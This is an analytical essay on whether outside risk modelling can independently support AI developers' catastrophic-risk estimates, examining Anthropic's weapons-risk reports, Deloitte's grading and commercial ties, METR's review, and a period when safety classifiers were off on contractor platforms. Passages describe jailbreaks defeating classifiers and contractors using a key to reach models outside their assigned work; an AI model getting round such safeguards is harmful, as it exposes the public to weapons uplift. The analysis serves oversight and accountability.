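# Whether commissioned third-party risk modelling can independently support an AI developer's risk estimates

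## What it means to commission a risk model and call it independent

A risk model is an explicit account of how a harm could come about, with estimates of how likely each step is and how large the harm would be. Governments, banks, insurers and engineering firms use such models to decide what to build, insure or permit. They often have the modelling done by an outside party, such as a consultancy, a firm of actuaries, a university group or a non-profit institute. This is commonly called commissioned modelling. The organisation that will use the result requests the work and usually pays for it.

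Developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish risk reports assessing the catastrophic risks that their models and practices pose. Some draw on outside work, as Anthropic has done with consultants in estimating biological and chemical weapons risk. Readers tend to treat an outside estimate presented next to the developer's own as a second opinion. Whether it should count as one depends on where the outside party got its numbers. Calling the estimate "independent" does not settle that, because people use the word to mean several different things.

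### How a commission runs

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British civil service's guide to buying and producing modelling, describes four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis and sets out the requirements. An analyst designs an approach, agrees it with the commissioner and carries it out. An assurer checks the analyst's work and reports errors. An approver scrutinises the work of both the analyst and the assurer, and confirms that the checking was adequate.

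An AI developer that commissions a risk model first sets the question. It might ask how much a given AI model raises the chance that a small group with some scientific training could produce a known pathogen. That choice limits the findings, since a modeller who answers this question will have nothing to report about states, large groups, or what several AI models make possible together. The developer then supplies test results, usage data, perhaps access to the AI model itself, and perhaps a study of uplift, meaning how much using an AI model increases a person's ability to carry out a task. The modeller builds scenarios and puts numbers on their steps. The developer's staff read a draft and comment on it. Some of their comments will correct mistakes about the system that no outsider could have caught, and others may press for a more favourable assumption. A reader of the finished document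 usually cannot tell which changes came from which kind of comment. Finally, a decision-maker uses the result, often as one figure in a longer argument.

The Government Analysis Function recommends that analysts keep a log that describes each assumption, estimates its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when, why, and who signed it off. A separate log covers the data, including whatever the commissioner provided. These logs may be the most useful documents a commission can produce for an outside reader, because they show which numbers came from the client. But the guidance is written for government, and a private client can choose not to keep such logs or not to publish them.

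The guide requires the analyst and the assurer to be different people in every case. It has no equally strict rule separating either of them from the commissioner, which is reasonable for its purpose, because a department that commissions a forecast for its own planning suffers if the forecast is wrong. But a developer that publicly cites a risk estimate to support a decision to release a model benefits from a low figure, at least in the short run, whether or not the figure is right.

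### What the modeller builds

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as a combination of two activities. In scenario building, the modeller lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm. In risk estimation, the modeller assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. The simplest version multiplies a chain of factors: how many groups try to cause the harm each year, how often an attempt would succeed without AI, how much AI raises that chance, and how many people a successful attempt would kill.

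A score on a test of dangerous knowledge or skill is an input to a risk model, not an estimate of risk. Touzet and colleagues treat AI models' scores this way, and they criticise published work that stops at the scores. If an AI model answers most of a set of virology questions correctly, we can't infer anything about attacks per year without modelling the steps in between. Modelling those steps is the main service that outside modellers can offer a developer, whose staff may know a lot about the AI model but rather little about terrorist groups or laboratory work.

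Most links in the chain lack good data, and modellers have two standard ways of coping. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from specialists where data are scarce. The organiser trains the specialists to judge their own uncertainty, asks each of them for estimates, often over several rounds, and combines the answers. A varied panel helps because individual biases partly cancel out. (A bias that every panellist took from the same briefing document does not.)

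Monte Carlo simulation deals with the remaining uncertainty. The modeller replaces each single number with a range of plausible values. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the draws, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. This output looks more scientific than a single guess, but Touzet and colleagues warn against giving numbers extra weight just because they look precise, and add that quantitative methods are only as valid as their assumptions.

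### Five things "independent" can mean

Outside assessments of AI systems have often been less independent than the label suggests. Citing earlier research on audits, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in many audits the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of negative results. An arrangement may have one of these defects without the others, so it helps to distinguish at least five senses of "independent".

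Independence most commonly means that the modeller has no financial interest in which answer it reaches. A modeller paid a flat fee still has such an interest if it hopes for a further contract.

Independence can also mean that the modeller chooses its own question and method. Ziosi and colleagues cite an argument that clients who control the terms of an assessment also shape its methods and timetable, favouring quick quantitative techniques over slower study of how people use a system.

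A modeller has its own data when the numbers in the model come from sources that the client neither produced nor selected. Having its own access to the system is a separate matter, and lets the modeller run tests that the client did not think of or did not want. Ziosi and colleagues consider tests of an AI model's outputs alone insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment, but acknowledge that deeper access raises security concerns for developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, sides with developers on this trade-off in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need.

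Lastly, modellers need the freedom to publish, which protects readers against selective release as well as censorship. Suppose a client commissions three modellers, who estimate 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 attacks a year, and releases only the report with the lowest estimate. The public receives a biased figure even though every modeller was honest.

The table shows how these freedoms can come apart in four typical arrangements. They are illustrations and describe no particular organisation.

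| Arrangement | No financial interest | Own question and method | Own data | Own access | Free to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy paid to estimate one factor from the client's test results | No | Method only | No | No | No |
| Unpaid academics reading documents under a confidentiality agreement | Yes | Partly | No | No | With consent |
| Paid testing firm running its own tests on an unreleased model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on contract |
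| Charity-funded group working from public information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Released model only | Yes |

The charity-funded group looks best on most counts, but it can see the least of what the developer knows. The testing firm takes the developer's money but may well learn more. Independence can't be measured on a single scale, so a developer that describes its outside modeller as independent tells readers very little unless it says in which respect.

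### An error that impartiality does not repair

A small example with invented numbers shows why the source of the data matters so much. Suppose that groups make 0.5 attempts a year at some kind of attack, or one every two years. Without AI, 2% of attempts succeed. The developer has run a study and tells the modeller that its AI model doubles the chance of success. Then:

attempts per year × baseline chance × uplift = 0.5 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.02 successes per year,

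or one success in fifty years on average. Now suppose that the developer's study was wrong and the true uplift is tenfold. The figure should have been 0.5 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.1, one success in ten years. The estimate is too low by a factor of five.

The estimate would still be 0.02 if the modeller were unpaid, indifferent to the answer and free to publish everything, because the only information about uplift came from the client. The example does not require a dishonest developer. Ziosi and colleagues list ordinary reasons why tests understate what an AI system can do, including that testers may give the model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have.

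Simulation does not help either. If the modeller reflects uncertainty about the outside world with ranges of 0.25 to 1 for attempts and 1% to 4% for the baseline, but keeps the uplift at two, the results run from 0.005 to 0.08. Even ten thousand draws would never include the true value of 0.1. Allowing the uplift to vary between 1.5 and 3 raises the top of the range to 0.12, but the true value is still far out in the tail. The modeller would need some reason from outside the developer's study to choose a range wide enough to treat an uplift of ten as a serious possibility.

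The developer's own staff will presumably have used the twofold figure as well. If their estimate also comes out near 0.02, the agreement doesn't confirm either estimate, because it comes from a shared error, a mistake that two estimates have in common because they rely on the same data, assumptions or people. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to assess the risk from their models in aggregate as well as one by one, since common data, assumptions or methods can cause errors in several models at once. Statisticians can calculate how much a second estimate adds when its errors correlate with those of the first, and it adds nothing when the two estimates are equally good and share all their errors.

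The modeller could address the problem with the figure of 0.02 in three ways. It could run a separate uplift study, which would require money and access to the system. A specialist on its team might find a twofold uplift implausible and say so, which an impartial generalist would not have the expertise to do. Or the modeller could decline to vouch for the uplift and publish the result as a formula, 0.01 successes a year multiplied by the uplift. If the developer has said that it would not release a model above 0.05 successes a year, readers can then see that the decision depends on whether the uplift exceeds five, and can ask the developer about that. This last option costs almost nothing, but it makes the report less quotable.

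A commissioned model can still correct some of the developer's other errors. Suppose the developer's model held attempts fixed at 0.5 a year, and the outside modeller points out that a tool that makes success more likely will also lead more people to try. If attempts rise to one a year, the estimate doubles to 0.04, even if the developer's uplift figure stays the same. Touzet and colleagues find that published efforts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies of this kind between steps. A modeller who is free to choose the method can add them without new data from the client.

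### Modelling, validation, review and audit

"Third-party assessment" covers at least four jobs, and each of them would treat the doubtful uplift figure differently.

An outside party that builds a separate model starts from the question and works out its own answer. The Frontier Model Forum describes work of this general kind as "robustness" when assessors test a safety claim using methods they choose, and as "supplementation" when a developer brings in expertise or staff it lacks. The Forum says supplementation is less about evaluating claims than about designing specialised assessments for the developer's internal use. On that description, a consultant who estimates one factor for a developer's risk report is an extension of the developer's staff. A reader can conclude from a separate model that a competent outsider, given these inputs, reached this figure. How much more the reader can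 conclude depends on how many of the inputs the outsider found independently.

Validation means checking a model's data, assumptions and calculations, and comparing its predictions with outcomes where outcomes exist. Part of the job is catching simple errors, such as 0.2 typed for 0.02. The larger part is asking whether the model suits its purpose and where its inputs came from, so a good validator would want to see the uplift study. One way to check the study is to rerun it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replication often reveals implementation mistakes and unexpected sensitivity to how testers phrase a request. But if the study was badly designed, for example because it set the wrong task or gave participants too little time, a faithful replication will produce the same twofold uplift.

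The Federal Reserve divides validation into assessing whether the model is conceptually sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it once it is in use. It also observes that comparison with outcomes helps to evaluate expert judgement where a model relies heavily on it. Models of AI catastrophe rely on expert judgement about as heavily as a model can, but there are no outcomes to compare them with. In the example, if attacks occur independently of one another, the probability of ten years without a successful one is about 82% at a rate of 0.02 a year and about 37% at 0.1. Such a decade would be unsurprising at either rate, so nobody could use it to choose between the two estimates with any confidence.

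In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks manage model risk (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), points out that the new text gives less weight to the validator's independence. The old guidance dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, pay, and the authority to challenge a model's builders, whereas the new guidance treats the rigour of the review as what matters. The emphasis on rigour is reasonable, since a validator with a fully independent reporting line can still do shallow work. The regulators also still ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. But the relaxation probably suits banks better than it would suit AI developers. A bank that validates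 its credit models badly will eventually see loans default at rates the models didn't predict. Where no such evidence will arrive, outsiders can't easily tell whether a review was rigorous, and the reviewer's formal position is one of the few things they can inspect.

In external review, an outside party examines whether a developer's evidence supports its stated conclusion. The reviewer need not produce its own estimate and may write only that, for example, a twofold uplift does not follow from the study described. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults that such reviewers commonly find, including selective use of favourable data and arguments that treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. It also notes that the documents describe a system as its designers intended it, so a reviewer who does no testing will not see how it behaves under stress. A favourable review gives readers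 grounds to believe that the conclusion follows from the evidence the developer showed the reviewer.

An audit of procedures is narrower. It checks whether the developer did what it had undertaken to do, such as running the tests its policy requires and having the right people sign the results. The Federal Reserve expects a bank's internal auditors to judge whether model validation is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, but it does not generally expect them to repeat the validation. A developer could pass this sort of audit even if its uplift figure were five times too low.

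### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have a stricter vocabulary than any used in AI for describing what an outsider's statement entitles other people to believe. Assurance is a stated degree of confidence, given by an assessor to a third party, that a claim is correct. The general standard for such work outside financial audits, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, 2015), requires the assessor to gather enough evidence to express a conclusion that will raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the claim. The assessor measures the claim against agreed benchmarks, called criteria. The standard recognises two levels of assurance, which differ in how far the assessor reduces the risk of endorsing a claim that is materially wrong.

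For reasonable assurance, the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the information is, in all material respects, properly prepared according to the criteria. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports in the negative, stating whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. Staff of the IAASB, the international standard-setter, call limited assurance "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance in *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025). They equate reasonable assurance with what a financial audit provides and limited assurance with what a review provides, a term accountants use more narrowly than AI developers do. The ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains that even in a reasonable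 assurance engagement, the assessor never reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to nil.

Under this standard, consulting is not assurance, and neither is an engagement in which an accountant only carries out procedures agreed with the client. Most commissioned risk modelling is therefore not assurance, because the consultant advises the client and has not undertaken to tell anyone else that the client's claim is correct. When the client quotes the estimate in a public document, it presents private advice as evidence for outside readers.

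An assessor would face two obstacles in giving proper assurance on an estimate of catastrophic risk. First, the IAASB requires suitable criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and Ziosi and colleagues find little consensus even on the protocols and scope of outside AI assessments. Second, the estimate concerns the future. According to the New Zealand standard-setter XRB, the sustainability standard adds wording to the assurance report to make clear that the assessor does not assure the outcome of forward-looking information. Reasonable assurance on the figure of 0.02 would therefore mean that the developer had prepared it properly, by a stated method and from sound evidence, but would not guarantee how many attacks will occur.

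An assessor's conclusion would be worth much more than a consultant's estimate, mainly because an assessor who could not obtain adequate evidence about the uplift would have to qualify the conclusion and, if that was not enough, decline to give one or resign where the law allows it. A consultant in the same position may still deliver the estimate with a caveat.

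## Consultants in Anthropic's estimates of biological and chemical weapons risk

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names some of the outside experts behind its weapons risk estimates and describes part of their work, so the extent of their contribution is roughly clear. The main source is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. In it, Anthropic considers how far Claude might help individuals or small groups with modest resources obtain a known chemical or biological weapon, and concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk in this category is "very low but not negligible". It assesses novel weapons separately, because they would probably require a better-resourced group, and rates that risk as low with substantial uncertainty.

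### What the outside experts did

Anthropic writes that it developed its views by consulting experts, including some from Deloitte Consulting and SecureBio. Deloitte, a global network of accounting and consulting firms, had bought the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation that designs tests of what AI models know about virology. Anthropic also drew on a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum for its threat models, which describe who might cause harm and how.

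It is hard to tell how much that acknowledgement covers, because it comes at the end of a discussion of how much damage a pandemic does, how often terrorists have used such weapons, and why Anthropic worries more about biological weapons than chemical ones. The experts may have shaped all of this or only the last point. Anthropic doesn't report whether they agreed with each other or whether anyone offered a probability. It writes that past attacks have been rare, with limited casualties, and that AI could materially raise the chance of more. It supports the second claim with a report from GovAI, a research institute, not with anything its consultants wrote.

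The experts' work on tests is easier to trace. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days red-teaming Claude (testing it adversarially), using long conversations to try to get help with known biological weapons. They tested both the standard version and one that Anthropic had trained to help without refusing. With Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, they noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but also critical errors that would stop many attackers from succeeding. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, they saw some improvement over earlier models, but not enough to increase harm.

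SecureBio, Deloitte and the scientific services company Signature Science helped develop long virology tasks that a model has to complete from start to finish. Two of these tasks had a threshold of 0.8. The best scores on them were 0.89 and 0.91 among Anthropic's more heavily protected models, and 0.76 and 0.64 among its less protected models. SecureBio also wrote a multiple-choice virology exam with images. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the February report, scored 48% on it, while human experts scored 22%. Anthropic includes the exam only to show a trend, because even its older models beat the experts.

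A developer with only machine-learning staff would struggle to produce tests like these. Having outsiders write the questions also makes it harder for the developer to choose ones its model happens to fail.

### The uplift trial

A model can beat virologists in an exam without being much use to a novice. Anthropic makes this point on the website of its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, and argues for evaluations that involve real people in conditions close to the actual threat. In the February report, its controlled trial of uplift comes closest to such an evaluation.

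Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Claude, while the other participants could use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times the control score, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, or 1.70 times. The ratio for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53.

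Anthropic compares these ratios with a threshold of 2.8, above which a model should have the stronger protections that the company calls ASL-3. It doesn't attribute that number to anyone outside the company. In the same report, Anthropic explains that the pass mark for an unrelated test of research ability reflects the judgement of the person who designed the test suite, but it doesn't explain where the 2.8 came from. Presumably Anthropic chose it. The threshold may be sensible, but readers can't tell why it is 2.8 rather than 2 or 4.

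The uncertainty range for Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 also extends above the 2.8 threshold. With the control group at 25%, the threshold corresponds to a score of 70%. The range around the Opus 4 score runs from 50% to 76%, which gives ratios from 2.0 to about 3.0 even if we treat the control score as exact. The range for Sonnet 4 gives ratios of about 1.2 to 2.1, well below the threshold. In the February report, Anthropic doesn't give the number of participants or explain whether the ± is a standard error or a wider interval, so it's hard to say how likely the true ratio for Opus 4 was to exceed 2.8.

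Deloitte's grading matters more than it might seem, because a ratio of marks changes with the strictness of the marker. Suppose that an equally honest grader had taken five percentage points off every plan in both groups, or had added five points to every plan:

| Marking | Control | Opus 4 | Opus 4 ratio | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 42% | 1.7 |
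| Five points stricter | 20% | 58% | 2.9 | 37% | 1.9 |
| Five points more lenient | 30% | 68% | 2.3 | 47% | 1.6 |

The stricter grader would have put Opus 4 over the threshold without favouring anyone. A second firm marking a sample of the same plans would show how large this effect is. Anthropic doesn't mention a second marker or say whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from people who had used Claude.

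Another problem with using 2.53 as the uplift in a risk model is that the trial measured marks on a rubric, not successful attempts. Every participant who used Opus 4 made at least one critical failure. If success means a plan without a critical failure, none of them succeeded, and the trial gives no evidence that Opus 4 raised the success rate. But the uplift could also be much larger than 2.53. Suppose an attack has three essential steps, and a novice's chance of getting each one right rises from 25% to 63%. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all three right rises from about 1.6% to 25%, a sixteenfold increase. The marks are compatible with either reading, and a modeller would need to know how attacks fail to choose between them.

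Anthropic acknowledges several limits on its risk estimates. It says its test results don't easily show how much Claude would help someone working on a complex project for months. It also says that it doesn't know enough about attackers' skills, and that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people don't get from written instructions. For safety reasons, it has to test stand-ins for the dangerous tasks rather than the tasks themselves.

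The trial was also out of date by the time Anthropic cited it, because the company never ran it, or the Deloitte red-teaming, on Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains that it reserves the expensive trials for weaker models, where the result can decide whether lighter protections are enough. That is a reasonable way to spend the money, but it means Deloitte's judgements in the February report concerned a model at least two generations behind the one Anthropic was then selling as its best.

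### From scores to a rating

Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but Anthropic gave it the stronger protections because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed them. Deloitte's finding of increased risk during red-teaming seems to have supported this more cautious decision. That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic hires consultants only to reassure people.

Anthropic has since applied the stronger protections to every model about as capable as Opus 4 or more capable. It remains highly uncertain whether these models could significantly help people with basic technical training cause a catastrophe. For the most capable models, the conclusion that the risk is "very low" therefore depends on the safeguards rather than on the tests.

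The most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that read what users send to Claude and Claude's replies, and block dangerous material. Attackers try to get past them with jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that defeat a model's protections. Outsiders also help Anthropic find jailbreaks. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new one that works across its test questions, and on average more than a hundred people a month have taken part in the search. Contractors also look for jailbreaks on sale in hidden parts of the web. These people find weaknesses, and Anthropic judges how much risk remains. Neither Deloitte nor SecureBio is named in this half of the argument.

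The February report contains one figure a risk modeller could use. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. By February, it knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months, but it admitted that jailbreaks found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

An outside modeller with Anthropic's repair records could have added an estimate of how often jailbreaks stay available long enough to matter. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need Claude's help over weeks or months. If jailbreaks were available on 10% of days, someone who needed a month of continuous help would get it if those days came in a single 36-day block, but not if they were scattered singly through the year. The length of each period of availability therefore matters more than the total share of days, and slow repairs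 would lengthen those periods.

Anthropic instead combined the evidence by judgement. It chose the phrase "very low but not negligible" itself and attaches no number to it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, which discusses the company's next report, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". Without one, an outside expert who disagreed with the rating could not easily say by how much.

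### Whether an outsider has put a number on the risk

The February report's discussion of known weapons includes no estimates by Deloitte, SecureBio or any other party Anthropic consulted of the probability of an attack or the expected deaths or damage. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a different part of the report, but SecureBio later reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

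The situation is similar for a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the public evidence on chemical and biological ("CB") weapons, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the scarce expertise needed for a novel weapon. But the reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to assess this risk before release, even though it had given outsiders a near-final version to examine for other dangers. They also note that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

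News coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report mentions no outside estimate either, though a short article could easily leave one out. We also cannot infer from Anthropic's practice what OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have published in their system cards, the documents developers issue with new models to describe their tests.

On the published evidence, Anthropic used its consultants for advice and testing, and did not publish a risk model from them. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar distinction on its Transparency Hub, which lists work with outside experts on threat models, and consultations with specialists, separately from evaluations by "independent organizations". Its examples of such organizations are two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a research group that tests AI models.

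Consultation gives an outside reader much less to check than a commissioned quantitative model would. A consultant might tell Anthropic that few groups attempt such attacks and that a lack of laboratory skill holds them back more than a lack of information. Anthropic's staff weigh this advice against other evidence and write the conclusion in their own words. The consultant may be right on both points and still think the total risk is five times higher than Anthropic does, but readers would not know. A modeller, by contrast, has to state each factor and sign the resulting estimate. If Anthropic disagreed, it could say which factor it rejected and why.

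Recording each expert's answer also helps. Suppose that three experts put the annual chance of a successful attack by a small group at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Their ordinary average is 0.37%, while their geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest answer, is 0.1%. The choice of average therefore changes the estimate almost fourfold. A modeller who publishes the three answers lets readers see the effect of this choice and the hundredfold disagreement among the experts. A developer that consulted the same experts informally could describe any of these figures as "very low".

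There is still a decent case for consulting experts without commissioning a risk model. Multiplying three guesses together doesn't produce a reliable estimate, and a detailed public model of how such attacks fail could show an attacker which obstacles to work on. Anthropic already redacts parts of its report for public safety. But the security concern applies mainly to the attack scenarios. A modeller could publish a final range and the spread of the experts' answers without describing how anyone would carry out an attack.

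### Deloitte's commercial ties to Anthropic

While Deloitte was contributing to this evidence, it also had a large and growing commercial relationship with Anthropic. Newsio's *Anthropic lands its biggest enterprise deployment ever with Deloitte deal* (2025) dates the public start of their partnership to 2024. On 6 October 2025 the companies announced an expansion, which Anthropic's *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network* (2025) describes as the largest deployment of Claude to any business customer up to then. The companies also agreed to train and certify 15,000 Deloitte staff on Claude and to build products together for regulated industries. An executive quoted by Newsio said both sides were investing "a significant amount", in money or engineering time.

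Deloitte is a customer of Anthropic and also earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude. Anthropic lists it as one of its *Service partners*, the consultancies it recommends for this work. Anthropic does not disclose in the February report what it paid for the grading and red-teaming, but the fee would probably be small compared with the value of the wider partnership.

Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so Deloitte probably graded the trial's plans after its partnership with Anthropic began in 2024 and before the partnership expanded in October 2025. The companies may already have been negotiating the expansion. Anthropic cited the grades in February 2026, four months after the expansion, and didn't mention the larger deal alongside them.

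The deal did not obviously give Deloitte a strong reason to rate Claude as safer than it is. A finding that Claude needs tighter controls on biology would matter little to a bank that uses it to draft reports. Deloitte also has a reputation to protect, and its red-teamers did report increased risk. The conflict of interest is stronger in the life sciences, where the biological classifiers affect legitimate customers. The October announcement names healthcare and life sciences among the industries that the joint products will serve, and Anthropic's partner page lists them as one of Deloitte's two fields. Graders who conclude that Claude is dangerous in biology help to justify restrictions on a market that their own firm is trying to develop.

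Little is public about any safeguards against this. The October announcement doesn't mention Deloitte's work on weapons risk. It says the member firms of the Deloitte network are legally separate, but that statement concerns liability and doesn't show that the people who assess Claude are separate from the people who sell services around it. Anthropic's summary of its code of conduct for vendors covers legal compliance, labour and human rights, responsible sourcing, and data protection and privacy, with additional security terms for vendors that handle its data. The summary has no rule about evaluators who have other business with Anthropic.

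Deloitte may well have internal rules that keep its biosecurity staff separate from its sales staff, but readers can't take them into account unless one of the companies discloses them. Anthropic could cheaply address much of the problem by hiding from the graders which plans came from Claude users, having a firm with no stake in Claude regrade a sample, and disclosing the partnership next to the scores. The first two measures would improve the trial even if Deloitte had no conflict of interest.

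### The classifier gap

A modeller with no conflict of interest and a much larger budget would still have missed a problem that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the problem, drawing on the company's second risk report. Outside contractors help train Anthropic's models by conversing with them and rating their answers. The blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms these contractors used from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with the stronger protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

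The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged material, so the usual review systems received nothing. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic now thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

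The gap already existed when Anthropic published its February rating. In August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it revised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's February report lists the users it had deliberately exempted from the classifiers: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and an unspecified number of people with US security clearances working on classified networks. A careful outside modeller working from this report would have estimated the risk that one of these users was malicious or lost control of an account. Leaving aside the cleared users, that estimate would have covered a little over 10,000 people, but the true number was more than 60,000. If the risk rises in proportion to the number of people, the estimate would have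 been too low by a factor of nearly six, and by more if the vendors screened people less carefully than Anthropic did.

Testing the public version of Claude would not have revealed this, because the classifiers worked there. The people looking for jailbreaks were attacking a version with the classifiers on, and Deloitte's red-teamers had used a model without safeguards, as Anthropic intended. A contractor might have noticed that Claude answered a question it should have refused, but could not have known whether Anthropic had allowed the answer on purpose, or that the same thing was happening across the whole system.

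Reading Anthropic's documents or interviewing its staff in February would probably not have helped much either, because the company had left these platforms out of its own analysis. An outsider would have needed to ask for a list of every route by which people reached the models and compare the number of exchanges on each route with the number the classifiers had processed. On the contractor platforms, the classifiers had processed none. The check is simple but requires access to Anthropic's internal records.

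After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could be used for both good and harm, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

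That is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided that Sonnet 5 didn't miss much. It is less informative about the rating, because a rating is supposed to describe how likely harm was before anyone knew the outcome. A group of fifty thousand people with weak screening could easily include no would-be attackers in one eleven-month period and still pose a serious risk. Anthropic also ran the search itself, using its own model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board, could have demanded an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

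More broadly, Anthropic concluded from the episode that other similar problems, still unknown to it, are now more likely. The August report describes another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, is among the company's most capable and was exposed without its blocking biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this failure from an outside tip.

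A modeller can allow for undiscovered gaps by adding a branch for unlisted routes. To quantify that branch, the modeller would want to know how many gaps Anthropic has found, how long each had been open and how hard the company had looked. Anthropic holds almost all of that information too.

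## Outside reviews of developers' risk reports

An external reviewer judges a developer's finished case, unlike the consultants on weapons who helped Anthropic build its case. In May 2026, METR published such a review, which found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. Anthropic had held the right to block the review's publication.

### Anthropic's argument about automated research

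The review covers one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the danger that AI models could take over research and development. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. As METR reconstructs the argument, Anthropic uses AI research, the field it understands best, as an early indicator for other fields, and claims that Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. A model that can't do that job can't fully automate AI research, and presumably can't automate other sciences either, so Anthropic considers the risk low for the time being.

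Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests could no longer support the claim about entry-level researchers, because its models had reached the top of the scale on them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Five people did not choose the lowest answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It said the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

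### Why METR found the evidence inadequate

The lowest answer employees could choose on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR points out that this answer is compatible with any probability from 0 to 50%, which is far too wide a range to support the words "very low". It suggests adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

METR also thinks the survey's design may have biased people towards reassuring answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level above the ASL-3 protections, and the opening line described the survey as a main input on ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up in direct messages only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong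 pressure on anyone. But one-sided follow-up can distort a result even without pressure. Some of the other eleven may have had a harder threshold in mind than Anthropic intended, which follow-up questions could have revealed.

METR treats the small sample as a minor issue. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 18% of the time (0.9 to the power of 16). That is a real weakness, but a bigger sample would not have helped much while the form had no box below 50%. METR also doubts that staff can judge these things accurately, because it has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. If staff do misjudge them, surveying more people would mostly measure their mistaken view more precisely.

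METR also objects to a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. It thinks AI research is probably an early indicator for other fields, but it wants Anthropic to argue this explicitly, ideally by comparing progress in several sciences. METR did not look into this itself because it lacks expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

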